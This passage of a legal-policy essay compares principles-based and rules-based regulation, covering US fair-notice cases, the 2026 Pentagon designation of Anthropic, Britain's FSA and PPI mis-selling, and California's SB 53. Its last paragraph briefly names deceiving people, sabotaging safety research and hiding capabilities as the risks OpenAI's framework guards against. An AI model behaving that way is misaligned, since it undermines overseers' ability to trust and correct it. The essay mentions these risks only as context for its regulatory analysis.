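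Clearer wording would fix the vagueness. A regulator that changes its reading of a rule can limit the new reading to later releases, even if it is no more precise than the old one. Neither step helps a developer that the regulator has singled out. Officials can also enforce a precise rule selectively, as when police stop one car in a line of speeding cars, but a vague duty makes the selection easier to hide.

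American courts give companies little protection against selective enforcement. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), a maker of car parts asked the courts to postpone an order against it until the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had acted against its competitors. The Supreme Court refused, leaving the choice of targets to the FTC unless it patently abused its discretion. A company has a better chance if it can show that officials punished it for something the Constitution protects, such as speech.

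### Broad duties in American courts

The leading modern case on fair notice, *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), concerned a ban on "indecent" broadcasts. The Federal Communications Commission's 2001 guidance had given weight to whether a programme dwelt on offensive material. In 2004 the Commission announced that a single expletive could break the law, and it applied this stricter approach to programmes that had already aired. They included two awards shows on Fox in which celebrities swore and an episode of the police drama *NYPD Blue* on ABC with about seven seconds of nudity. ABC and its affiliates faced fines of about $1.24 million.

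The Supreme Court unanimously set aside the Commission's orders because the broadcasters did not have fair notice when they aired the programmes. It said notice is required so that companies can know what the law demands and officials have enough guidance not to act arbitrarily. But the Court did not decide whether "indecent" was too vague, and it left the Commission free to keep enforcing the ban. *Fox* therefore protects companies far better when a regulator changes what a rule means than when the rule was unclear from the start.

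*FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015) shows how little notice the law may require before a regulator enforces a broad duty. Hackers broke into the hotel company's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC sued under a general statute that prohibits "unfair" business practices and doesn't mention computers. It alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at critical points. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never issued rules on data security.

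The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case proceed. It held that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice that a court could find its conduct unfair under the statute, but not to know in advance exactly which security measures the FTC wanted. The statute weighs harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid against the benefits of the practice. The FTC had published a guide to data security and several complaints against other companies, and after the second break-in Wyndham could hardly have thought its defences were good. The company later settled. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, which alleges inadequate safeguards, may test how far similar reasoning extends to AI.

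The case against Wyndham was easy to make because its alleged failings were so basic. An AI developer that ran the usual tests and missed an unfamiliar danger could argue more convincingly that it could not have known the tests were inadequate. That argument would be much weaker if the developer had broken a clear commitment in its own published framework.

The FTC lost *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). An employee of LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had installed file-sharing software that exposed the records of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The Eleventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had acted unfairly, but struck down the order because it named no specific act that the company had to stop or perform. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, a judge would have to decide both what "reasonable" security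 meant and whether to punish the company for lacking it.

The two decisions are more consistent than they first appear. The FTC may accuse a company of breaking a broad duty, but if it wins, it can't simply order the company to obey that duty in future. After *LabMD*, the FTC began to write specific safeguards into its orders, such as encryption and yearly staff training. An AI regulator under the same constraint could charge a developer with inadequate testing, but its order would have to name the tests required. The regulator would still need the expertise to write rules, though only for one company at a time.

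### Judges, agencies and juries

Under *Chevron* (1984), federal judges deferred for forty years to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The majority objected that deference had let agencies keep changing their readings, so nobody could plan around them.

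This should make sudden changes of meaning rarer, but the Court left an exception that matters a great deal for principles. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly, but do not choose the answer themselves. A federal law requiring "reasonable" safeguards for AI might well count as such a grant. *Loper Bright* could also weaken the fair notice defence. The Third Circuit explained in *Wyndham* that companies are entitled to more precise notice when an agency asks a court to defer to its reading of the law, and agencies can now ask for deference less often.

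The Securities and Exchange Commission accused a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, of misleading investors, tried the case before its own judge and imposed a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury because the charge resembled traditional fraud and the penalty was meant to punish. The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency impose fines without a jury for breaches of detailed workplace safety rules.

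A federal duty to take "reasonable care" with AI models closely resembles the traditional law of negligence, while a duty to follow a named testing protocol is more like the rules in *Atlas Roofing*. If courts agreed, a case brought under a principle would be more likely to go before a jury than one brought under a rule. Jurors are independent of both the agency and the industry, but they don't explain their verdicts, so other developers would learn little about what the duty requires.

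*Loper Bright* and *Jarkesy* have less force against the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. State courts have their own rules on deferring to state agencies' readings of state law, and the federal right to a civil jury doesn't bind them. However, the constitutional requirement of fair notice does apply to the states.

### Legal certainty in the European Union

European courts recognise a general principle of legal certainty, under which rules must be clear and people must be able to foresee how officials will apply them. The courts enforce this principle more strictly when a rule can cost someone money. In practice, though, they expect companies to foresee a lot.

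AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, helped chemical manufacturers run price-fixing cartels by organising meetings and keeping records. It sold no chemicals, and argued that it could not have known that the EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements covered a mere helper. The Court of Justice upheld its fines in 2015. The judges accepted that courts may clarify a broad rule gradually, as long as the result was reasonably foreseeable at the time. They expected a professional firm to take legal advice on the risks. The court's adviser, Advocate General Wahl, had recommended the opposite outcome, which suggests the result was not obvious even to specialists.

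In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court also allowed the European Commission to set fines for a cartel under harsher guidelines issued after the conduct, because the companies should have known that the Commission might raise its fines. The American broadcasters in *Fox* did better, though the European companies had always known that cartels were illegal and only the size of the fines had changed. A developer fined by the Commission under the AI Act will have one strong protection, because the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine without deferring to the Commission's view of the right amount.

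### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A dispute over military purchasing has tested broad executive discretion more severely than any case about AI safety law. It concerned a national-security procurement power that Congress created to keep compromised technology out of government systems. That power is not a principles-based safety regime, and no regulator was deciding whether a model was safe for the public.

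The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the mostly undisputed history. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

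That autumn the Department asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. (One threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, the other as essential to it.)

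Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with it. An official wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One statute, section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. Challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

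In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms. According to the risk memo, Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but neither side disputed in court that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that the company might poison a future version.

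Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake beforehand, but it learned the grounds for the designation only through the lawsuit. Lin found that this violated Anthropic's constitutional right to be heard. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the government had labelled a "Chinese military company". The government must disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company answer before applying such a label, unless it can show a particular need for urgency.

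Lin also found that officials had skipped steps the law required. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters named none. Departmental rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead. On 4 March, two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Anthropic to say "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism.

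The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had ample support for seeing a risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute about an overseas operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The majority was satisfied that the Department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons and then let it respond. The 2018 Act allows officials to delay notice in urgent national security cases. According to Anthropic (2026), the determination of 3 March did not reach the company until 19 March.

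The judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.) Anthropic's reasons for its conduct therefore did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with deceptive acts by people who intended harm. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor that is able and willing to enforce restrictions the Department considers unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk.

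The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and that the Department acted only when the negotiations collapsed. Henderson didn't reach this question because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation.

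### How two courts read the same events

The two rulings on the statutes could both be right, since "any person" is plainly wider than "an adversary" and "manipulate" is arguably wider than "subvert". Before the appeals decision, the government similarly argued that the designations were distinct actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

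The different wording doesn't explain why Lin and the majority disagreed about motive. Lin emphasised that nobody had recorded a security concern before Hegseth announced his decision, while the majority emphasised that years of public criticism had brought no punishment. Neither point establishes the motive, because Anthropic refused the contract term and made its sharpest public criticism at almost the same time.

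The judges also looked at different parts of the technology. Lin focused on what happens after delivery, when Anthropic can do nothing to the model. The majority was more concerned with the restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model beforehand. That is a reasonable worry for an army, since no test can cover every order a soldier might give. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government's side, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of operational uncertainty, but he agreed with Lin that the words "national security" cannot end a court's review. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports a simpler answer to the worry about trained restrictions from Anthropic's lawyer, who said the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs.

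All three grievances appear in this case. "Manipulate" was vague enough to divide three appeals judges. The Department accepted the terms for months and then treated them as a security risk, which resembles changing a rule's meaning after the conduct, although Anthropic did get three days' warning. The claim of selective treatment is the most disputed, because Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

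On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November, so the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force despite the victory in California. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

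An AI safety regulator would probably have less freedom than Hegseth did. Judges defer heavily to the military, especially during a conflict, and a government has more latitude when choosing its suppliers than when imposing fines. But an ordinary regulator could also stretch a broad word in its statute to cover a company that had annoyed it. In California, fixed procedures did much to restrain the government. It was far easier to see that a letter to Congress lacked the discussion the statute required than to prove that Anthropic was not a risk. A legislature that wants to keep a duty broad can still set exact rules for who must assess the evidence and what they must put in writing.

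The case also shows how a government can pressure a developer without using its safety laws. A company that sells to the state may hesitate to contest a safety finding if it fears losing its contracts. Other firms may also avoid doing business with it. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Calfee and Craswell's model predicts this kind of wide safety margin, although here the contractors are protecting themselves and Anthropic loses the business.

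### Asking for guidance and going to court

Defenders of flexible law reply that frontier developers have excellent lawyers and can ask a regulator what it wants, and that judges will stop officials who abuse their power. American courts accept much of this. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation, partly because businesses can study the law in advance and ask officials to clarify it. The argument is stronger for five AI companies worth billions than for Flipside, a shop that sold drug paraphernalia.

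But guidance protects a company only as far as the regulator is willing to stand by it. In the EU, a company can rely on precise and unconditional assurances from the responsible authority, but regulators seldom give any. The Court of Justice held in *Schenker* (2013) that freight companies could be fined even though a lawyer had told them their arrangement was legal. Together with the *AC-Treuhand* decision, this means a company must take legal advice but can't count on it as a defence.

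Courts do correct abuse, but often too late. The broadcasters won *Fox* about nine years after the *NYPD Blue* episode. Jarkesy won eleven years after the SEC brought its case. LabMD stopped operating in 2014, the year after the FTC's complaint, and won four years later. Most companies don't fight. The FTC announced its fiftieth data-security settlement in January 2014, before any appeals court had decided whether it had the authority to bring such cases.

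Anthropic got relief much faster, winning a temporary order 23 days after the determination. It could afford two lawsuits at once, and former judges, military officers and rival companies' employees filed briefs supporting it. Even so, it expected the government's actions to cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone if they stood. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, the judges described the possible losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported. A start-up that lost a similar share of its revenue might not have survived until the hearing.

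Judges can also correct a regulator's harshness much more easily than its leniency. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in executions. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An AI developer can sue over a wrongful fine, but the people at risk from its model will usually have no way to challenge a regulator's leniency in federal court.

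## Britain's principles-based financial regulation and its aftermath

Courts rarely force a lenient regulator to act, so its leniency may become apparent only when a firm collapses. In September 2007 customers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, to withdraw their savings. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated most of the country's financial firms from 2001 until 2013, had been supervising the bank under its broad principles. In 2011 the FSA was making banks compensate customers for sales that the banks thought had followed its rules. Critics of flexible regulation can therefore cite the FSA as both too lenient and too harsh.

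### Eleven principles and a long rulebook

The FSA's eleven Principles for Businesses fitted on a single page. Among other things, they required firms to act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, and treat customers fairly. Black traces them to a turf war between the Securities and Investments Board and the industry-run bodies with which it shared the regulation of investment firms under a 1986 law. The Board could not order a body it had recognised to change its rules, and its only sanction was to withdraw recognition. The government eventually let the Board issue principles that bound every firm. The Board wrote ten, and the FSA based its own eleven on them.

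The FSA at first assured firms that it would rarely punish anyone for breaching a principle alone (Black, Hopper and Band, *Making a success of Principles-based regulation*, 2007). It had abandoned that position by April 2007, when it published a paper on its plans for a "more-principles-based" regime (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority Sets Out Future Of Regulation*, 2007).

The FSA gave four reasons for moving to principles-based regulation. It said that detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct, such as the mis-selling of financial products to the public, and that principles would last longer in a fast-changing market. It also expected senior managers and small firms to find principles easier to understand than detailed rules, and firms with fewer details to follow to think more about a requirement's purpose and less about its wording. Roy Leighton, chairman of the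 Financial Services Practitioner Panel, recalled in *The Practitioner Panel welcomes FSA paper on Principles-based regulation* that the industry had been asking the FSA to explain what it meant by the term.

The FSA cut its money laundering rules to two pages and replaced its conduct-of-business rulebook with one about half as long, according to Investment Executive. But thousands of pages of rules remained, partly because EU law required much of the detail.

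To help firms interpret the principles, the FSA encouraged trade associations to write guidance and offered to "confirm" it. A firm that followed confirmed guidance could use it as a "shield" against enforcement, and the FSA promised not to use it as a "sword" against firms that chose another method. The guidance was not a safe harbour in law, so the protection it gave was weaker. Firms gained some certainty and the FSA could draw on the industry's expertise, but the industry also got to write the first draft of guidance on its own obligations.

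### London, New York and Northern Rock

Politicians also liked principles-based regulation because London was competing with New York for international banking business, and banks found a flexible regulator attractive. New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer commissioned a report from the consultancy McKinsey, which recommended that the United States adopt principles too. But Roel Campos, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared London's junior stock market to a casino, though he later denied meaning it that way.

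Adair Turner, who became FSA chairman in 2008, described the effect of this competition to a parliamentary committee in February 2009. Economists in and outside the industry had believed that markets corrected themselves and that firms were the best judges of their own risks. Politicians had pressed the FSA on why it was so intrusive, not on whether it was looking closely enough at banks' business models. Supervisors therefore checked that a bank had the right procedures and reporting lines, and left its strategy to its managers. Turner told the committee that in retrospect the light touch had been a mistake, according to *FSA chair blames government for light-touch regulation*.

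Northern Rock relied heavily on borrowing in the money markets to finance its mortgages and ran short of cash when those markets froze in August 2007. The FSA's internal auditors then examined how their colleagues had supervised the bank since January 2005. Officials were supposed to review its risks every few years and carry out "close and continuous" monitoring in between to notice any new danger. Black describes the actual monitoring as remote and ad hoc, while the rest of the FSA assumed that far more was happening.

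Supervisors at the Financial Services Authority (FSA) held only eight "close and continuous" meetings with Northern Rock in more than two and a half years, according to Moore (2008) in *The blame game*. About eighteen months before the bank's rescue, an FSA panel decided that the bank needed only the lightest supervision and extended the time between major reviews from two years to three. The panel had not seen any serious financial analysis of the bank, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. The auditors could not fully establish what had happened before that decision. They also found that the team responsible had an "incomplete understanding" of close and continuous supervision, according to Pollock (2008) in *FSA's many failings*.

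The audit identified four main failings. Supervisors did not press the bank's managers hard enough about the weaknesses in its business model, and FSA managers did not check the supervisors' work. The FSA also assigned too few people to the bank and made poor use of the information it already had about risks. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, accepted that the supervision was not good enough but thought it "impossible to judge" whether better work would have changed the outcome, as Langton (2008) reported in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*.

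### "Very frightened of the FSA"

When the FSA's board published a summary of the audit in March 2008, it reaffirmed its support for more principles-based regulation, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. Its tone was very different a year later, after much of the banking system had needed rescuing.

Turner's review of the crisis, published in March 2009, blamed global economic imbalances, financial innovation of little social value and serious deficiencies in bank capital and liquidity requirements. An exaggerated faith in self-correcting markets lay behind all three, according to The Global Treasurer's *The FSA publishes the Turner Review* (2009). Sants said in a speech the same month that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Professional Adviser's *FSA admits weakness of 'principles-based'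 regulation* reported that he called it "illusory" to think the FSA could operate on principles alone, partly because the policymaking framework did not allow it.

Sants promised intrusive supervision based on judgements about the future, and 280 extra specialist and supervisory staff. Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009) quotes him as saying, "People should be very frightened of the FSA." The FSA began to interview candidates for the most influential jobs at financial firms, and between October 2008 and January 2010 it rejected 25 of the 332 people it saw. It also raised its fines and started to call itself "outcomes-focused". The FSA changed its behaviour far more than its rules, and the eleven principles stayed in the handbook.

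### Treating Customers Fairly

The FSA had been strict with firms that sold financial products to the public. Its Treating Customers Fairly programme rested on Principle 6, which requires a firm to pay due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly. The FSA developed this one sentence into six outcomes that firms had to achieve. For example, advice had to suit the customer, and firms could not unreasonably obstruct customers who wanted to complain or switch provider.

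Firms had to show they were treating customers fairly at every stage, from product design to complaint handling. They also had to send "mystery shoppers" to test their own sales staff. Some firms offered customer satisfaction surveys as evidence, but the FSA refused to accept these as proof that a product was suitable, because customers can be happy with a complicated product that is wrong for them.

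The FSA made these demands through speeches, discussion papers, examples of good and bad practice, and the threat of enforcement, rather than through new rules. Compliance officers and lawyers studied officials' speeches for hints of what the FSA wanted, and consultants profited from selling compliance systems. Black and colleagues thought the benefits to consumers might be very great, but noted that the industry's costs must have been significant and that firms had no clear outcomes to measure themselves against.

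The FSA was also bringing more cases based on principles alone, which rose from 30% of its enforcement actions in 2006/07 to 44% in 2007/08. A 2005 case against Citigroup shows why principles were useful. Five of the bank's traders in London had built a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds. They then bought some back at lower prices for a profit. The trades disrupted several markets for days. No rule prohibited this, because nobody had imagined it. The FSA found that Citigroup had failed to act with due care and to control its risks, fined it £4 million and took back nearly £10 million in profit.

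Black suggests several reasons why the FSA was strict with retail firms and lenient with large banks. Consumers vote, and Britain had a long history of mis-selling scandals. International banks could also move their business abroad more easily than retail firms could. In Principle 6, the FSA had deliberately defined "customers" to include only retail customers. But the other principles also applied to Northern Rock, and none of them required lenient supervision.

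### The banks go to court

Treating Customers Fairly did not prevent the payment protection insurance (PPI) scandal, one of Britain's largest mis-selling scandals. PPI covered loan repayments if, for example, the borrower became too ill to work. Banks sold it widely and profitably, including to people who could never have claimed. In the year to March 2009, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, upheld 89% of the PPI complaints it decided.

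The FSA's early penalties were modest. In May 2008 it fined the furniture chain Land of Leather £210,000 and its chief executive £14,000 for letting untrained staff sell payment protection insurance. In August 2010 it went much further, telling firms how to assess complaints about past sales and when to pay compensation. The British Bankers' Association (BBA) asked the High Court to declare these measures unlawful. The judge, Ouseley (2011), sets out the arguments in *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority*.

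The BBA first argued that because the FSA had barred customers from suing a firm for breaching a principle, a breach could not lead to compensation by another route either. Ouseley rejected this because the bar applied to claims for damages in court, whereas the ombudsman had to decide what was "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances" and could take the principles into account.

The second argument matters more for the choice between rules and principles. The FSA had written detailed rules on how to sell insurance, and the BBA argued that a firm that followed them had done everything the principles required on those points. One such dispute was over refunds on "single-premium" policies, where the bank added the whole premium to the loan and charged interest on it. A customer who repaid the loan early might get back much less than a proportionate share of the premium.

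The BBA read the rules as requiring the bank to put the refund terms in a written summary and tell the customer to read it. The FSA maintained that written information was not enough when most of the sale took place in conversation, and that the seller should have explained the terms, or pointed them out and given the customer time to read them. The BBA complained that this imposed a new duty on past sales. It also showed the court a 2006 decision in which the ombudsman rejected a complaint because the documents had disclosed the refund terms, and later decisions that went against firms. The ombudsman denied having changed its approach.

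The FSA replied that no rulebook could anticipate every way of selling a policy. It observed, for example, that no specific rule prohibited a firm from selling PPI to someone it knew could never claim. The BBA answered that the duty of integrity would cover such an extreme case. The FSA's handbook had also warned firms that the detailed rules did not exhaust the principles.

In April 2011 Mr Justice Ouseley rejected every ground of the challenge to the FSA's position on PPI mis-selling, according to Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011). The FSA's specific rules applied its principles to particular situations but did not replace them, so a firm could follow every rule and still owe customers compensation for breaching a principle.

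This is the strongest form of interpretive risk, because a firm can follow a detailed rule and still breach the principle behind it. This also makes principles effective against creative compliance. Banks had fair warning that the principles applied to them, but much less that they had to mention refund terms aloud. If a legislature wants compliance with a detailed code to be enough, it has to say so in the law.

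The banks decided not to appeal. By then, customers had made more than 1.5 million complaints, according to the FSA. Fountain Court put the expected cost of the measures at between £1.1 billion and £3.2 billion, and InsureReinsure put it at between £1.9 billion and £4.5 billion. Firms eventually paid £38.3 billion between 2011 and 2019, more than eight times the highest estimate.

Some of that followed from *Plevin v Paragon* (2014) rather than Ouseley's ruling. The borrower had not known that commission took about 72% of her PPI premium. The FSA's rules did not require anyone to tell her, but the Supreme Court held that the lender's silence made their relationship unfair under consumer credit law. As in the case Ouseley decided, following the specific rules did not protect lenders from losing under a broader test.

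### What failed?

Sants's remarks suggest that the principles were at fault. The principles left important decisions to bank managers, many of whom decided badly, and gave supervisors nothing definite to enforce. But Turner's review also found serious deficiencies in some of the most important requirements, such as those on bank capital, which were already detailed and numerical.

In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, Ford (2010) blames supervision. Under principles-based regulation, firms and officials are supposed to work out the details of a duty together. Ford argues that firms end up regulating themselves when officials stop asking sceptical questions. The approach therefore needs enough well-informed staff to stand up to the industry, an understanding of how complexity affects markets, and more diverse and independent regulators. Ford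 accepts that some requirements, perhaps including those on capital, may work better as fixed rules.

The Northern Rock audit strongly supports Ford's explanation. A supervisor who holds eight meetings in over two and a half years will probably miss a great deal under any kind of requirement. But the principles may still share some of the blame. An official under political pressure can justify inaction more easily when a bank is subject to a broad duty than when it has crossed a numerical limit. Britain relaxed its supervision of banks without repealing a single principle, so the public had little chance to notice.

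Black offers a third explanation, that the FSA was "not principles based enough". The FSA demanded evidence of fair treatment from firms that sold insurance, but never took the same approach to supervising banks' financial soundness. This explanation describes the FSA's behaviour well, but it is less convincing as a case for relying more on principles, because PPI mis-selling was widespread in the market where the FSA took its principles most seriously. The principles helped the FSA get customers their money back, but had not prevented the mis-selling.

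The United States had a much more rule-heavy system, but Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual still failed in September 2008. Black calls the crisis a global experiment in regulatory techniques and observes that "all of them failed at least once". The comparison between the two countries is poorly controlled, since they differed in many other ways and American law had left large parts of the derivatives market almost unregulated. Even so, the American failures make it hard to believe that more detailed rules alone would have saved Britain's banks.

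### Seven paradoxes, and the problem of trust

In 2008, while the crisis was still unfolding, Black described seven paradoxes of principles-based regulation. In each, principles can produce a benefit or something close to its opposite.

| Paradox | The benefit | What may happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | A general duty leaves room for judgement | Officials settle on a precise meaning that firms may not know |
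| Communication | Plain words make the purpose clear | Guidance piles up, and lawyers and regulators read the words differently |
| Compliance | Firms can choose their own methods | Firms play safe and copy one another |
| Enforcement | Officials can negotiate, and can act against unforeseen misconduct | Weak enforcement destroys credibility, while harsh enforcement makes firms demand rules |
| Internal management | Compliance staff gain influence | Weak compliance departments become overloaded |
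| Ethics | Firms ask what is right | Firms calculate what they can get away with |
| Trust | Firms and regulators learn to trust each other | Nothing works, because the trust was not there to begin with |

London's junior stock market illustrates the first paradox. Its rules did not specify what proportion of its shares a company had to offer to the public, but in practice the stock exchange expected at least 10%. Regular participants knew this, but an outsider would not have.

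The ethical paradox follows from interpretive risk. A firm that can't be sure what a duty requires may start to treat a breach as a business risk and compare the cost of complying with the likely fine. Consultants advised financial firms to do this, and the firm in Calfee and Craswell's model behaves the same way. Black notes that detailed rules do not necessarily avoid this problem or many of the others.

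Black considers trust the most important of the seven, because resolving it could resolve many of the rest. A firm will discuss its doubts openly only if it expects the regulator to explain its goals, apply them predictably and forgive an honest mistake. The regulator, in turn, can safely leave decisions to the firm only if it believes the firm will try to fulfil the purpose of a duty rather than do the least it can defend. Regular discussion can strengthen trust on both sides.

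But those discussions will go badly if the two sides don't trust each other at the start. A firm that distrusts the regulator will tell it as little as possible, and a regulator that expects evasion will punish every lapse. Principles can therefore help trust grow but can't create it on their own. By 2010 Black thought the trust between the FSA and the banks had gone, and that its loss might end principles-based regulation.

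A regulator can trust a firm to be candid and still check what it is told, so trust is compatible with the scepticism Ford wants from regulators. Northern Rock's supervisors at the FSA trusted the bank too much. They did not check what it told them, so they had no way to know whether their trust was justified.

### The Consumer Duty, car loans and AI

The government abolished the FSA in 2013. The Bank of England took over supervising banks' financial soundness, and a new Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) became responsible for how firms treat customers. The FCA kept the eleven principles and in 2023 added a twelfth, known as the Consumer Duty: "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also monitor the results, which their boards must review every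 year.

The Consumer Duty resembles Treating Customers Fairly but has a firmer basis in the rulebook. The FCA published more than a hundred pages of guidance to explain it. Customers still cannot sue over a breach. Some of the old pressures have returned. Since 2023 the FCA has had a legal objective to support Britain's growth and international competitiveness, and in 2025 the Treasury asked it to review how the Duty affects wholesale firms, the part of the industry that the FSA had treated most gently.

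A dispute over car loans has revived the arguments about PPI. Some lenders let car dealers choose the customer's interest rate and paid them more commission for a higher one, until the FCA banned the practice in 2021. In August 2025 the Supreme Court rejected the broadest claims against lenders but found that one buyer, Marcus Johnson, had been in an unfair relationship with his lender. The undisclosed commission on his loan was 55% of the total charge for credit. The Court applied the same broad provision of consumer credit law as in *Plevin* and also considered several other facts, so the judgment set no exact limit on commission.

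The FCA then tried to turn this broad test into one that firms could apply to millions of old loans. In October 2025 it proposed a compensation scheme covering about 14 million agreements going back to 2007, with expected redress of £8.2 billion. A commission would count as high if it reached 35% of the total cost of credit and 10% of the loan. Lenders objected that the scheme went well beyond the Court's decision, while consumer groups thought it would pay too little. The proposal relied on a statutory power to set up redress schemes. In 2011 the BBA had argued that the FSA should have used this power for PPI. Fixed thresholds make such a scheme workable, but a lender paying commission in 2010 could not have known what they would be.

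The FCA has applied the same philosophy to AI in finance. Rather than write special rules for AI, it relies on the Consumer Duty and on existing rules that make named senior managers answerable for their part of a firm. In 2025 it launched a programme that lets firms test AI systems in live markets with its support and ask questions before anything goes wrong. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach. It called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much senior managers need to understand about the systems they answer for.

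Without such guidance, a bank that lets a chatbot discuss loans with customers is in much the same position as the banks that sold PPI. It knows it must deliver good outcomes, but not how many of the chatbot's conversations it should check, or how the FCA will judge those checks several years later.

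## Enforcing general duties against AI developers in the United States

The meaning of a legal duty can be disputed even when the company bound by it wrote the terms. California's SB 53 binds the largest AI developers to their own safety frameworks, whereas British banks have to guess how the FCA will interpret a duty that the regulator wrote. Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, OpenAI and its critics were arguing about what OpenAI had promised.

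### What did OpenAI's framework require?

OpenAI classifies its models by risk under its Preparedness Framework. In early February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework requires special safeguards for such models. These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

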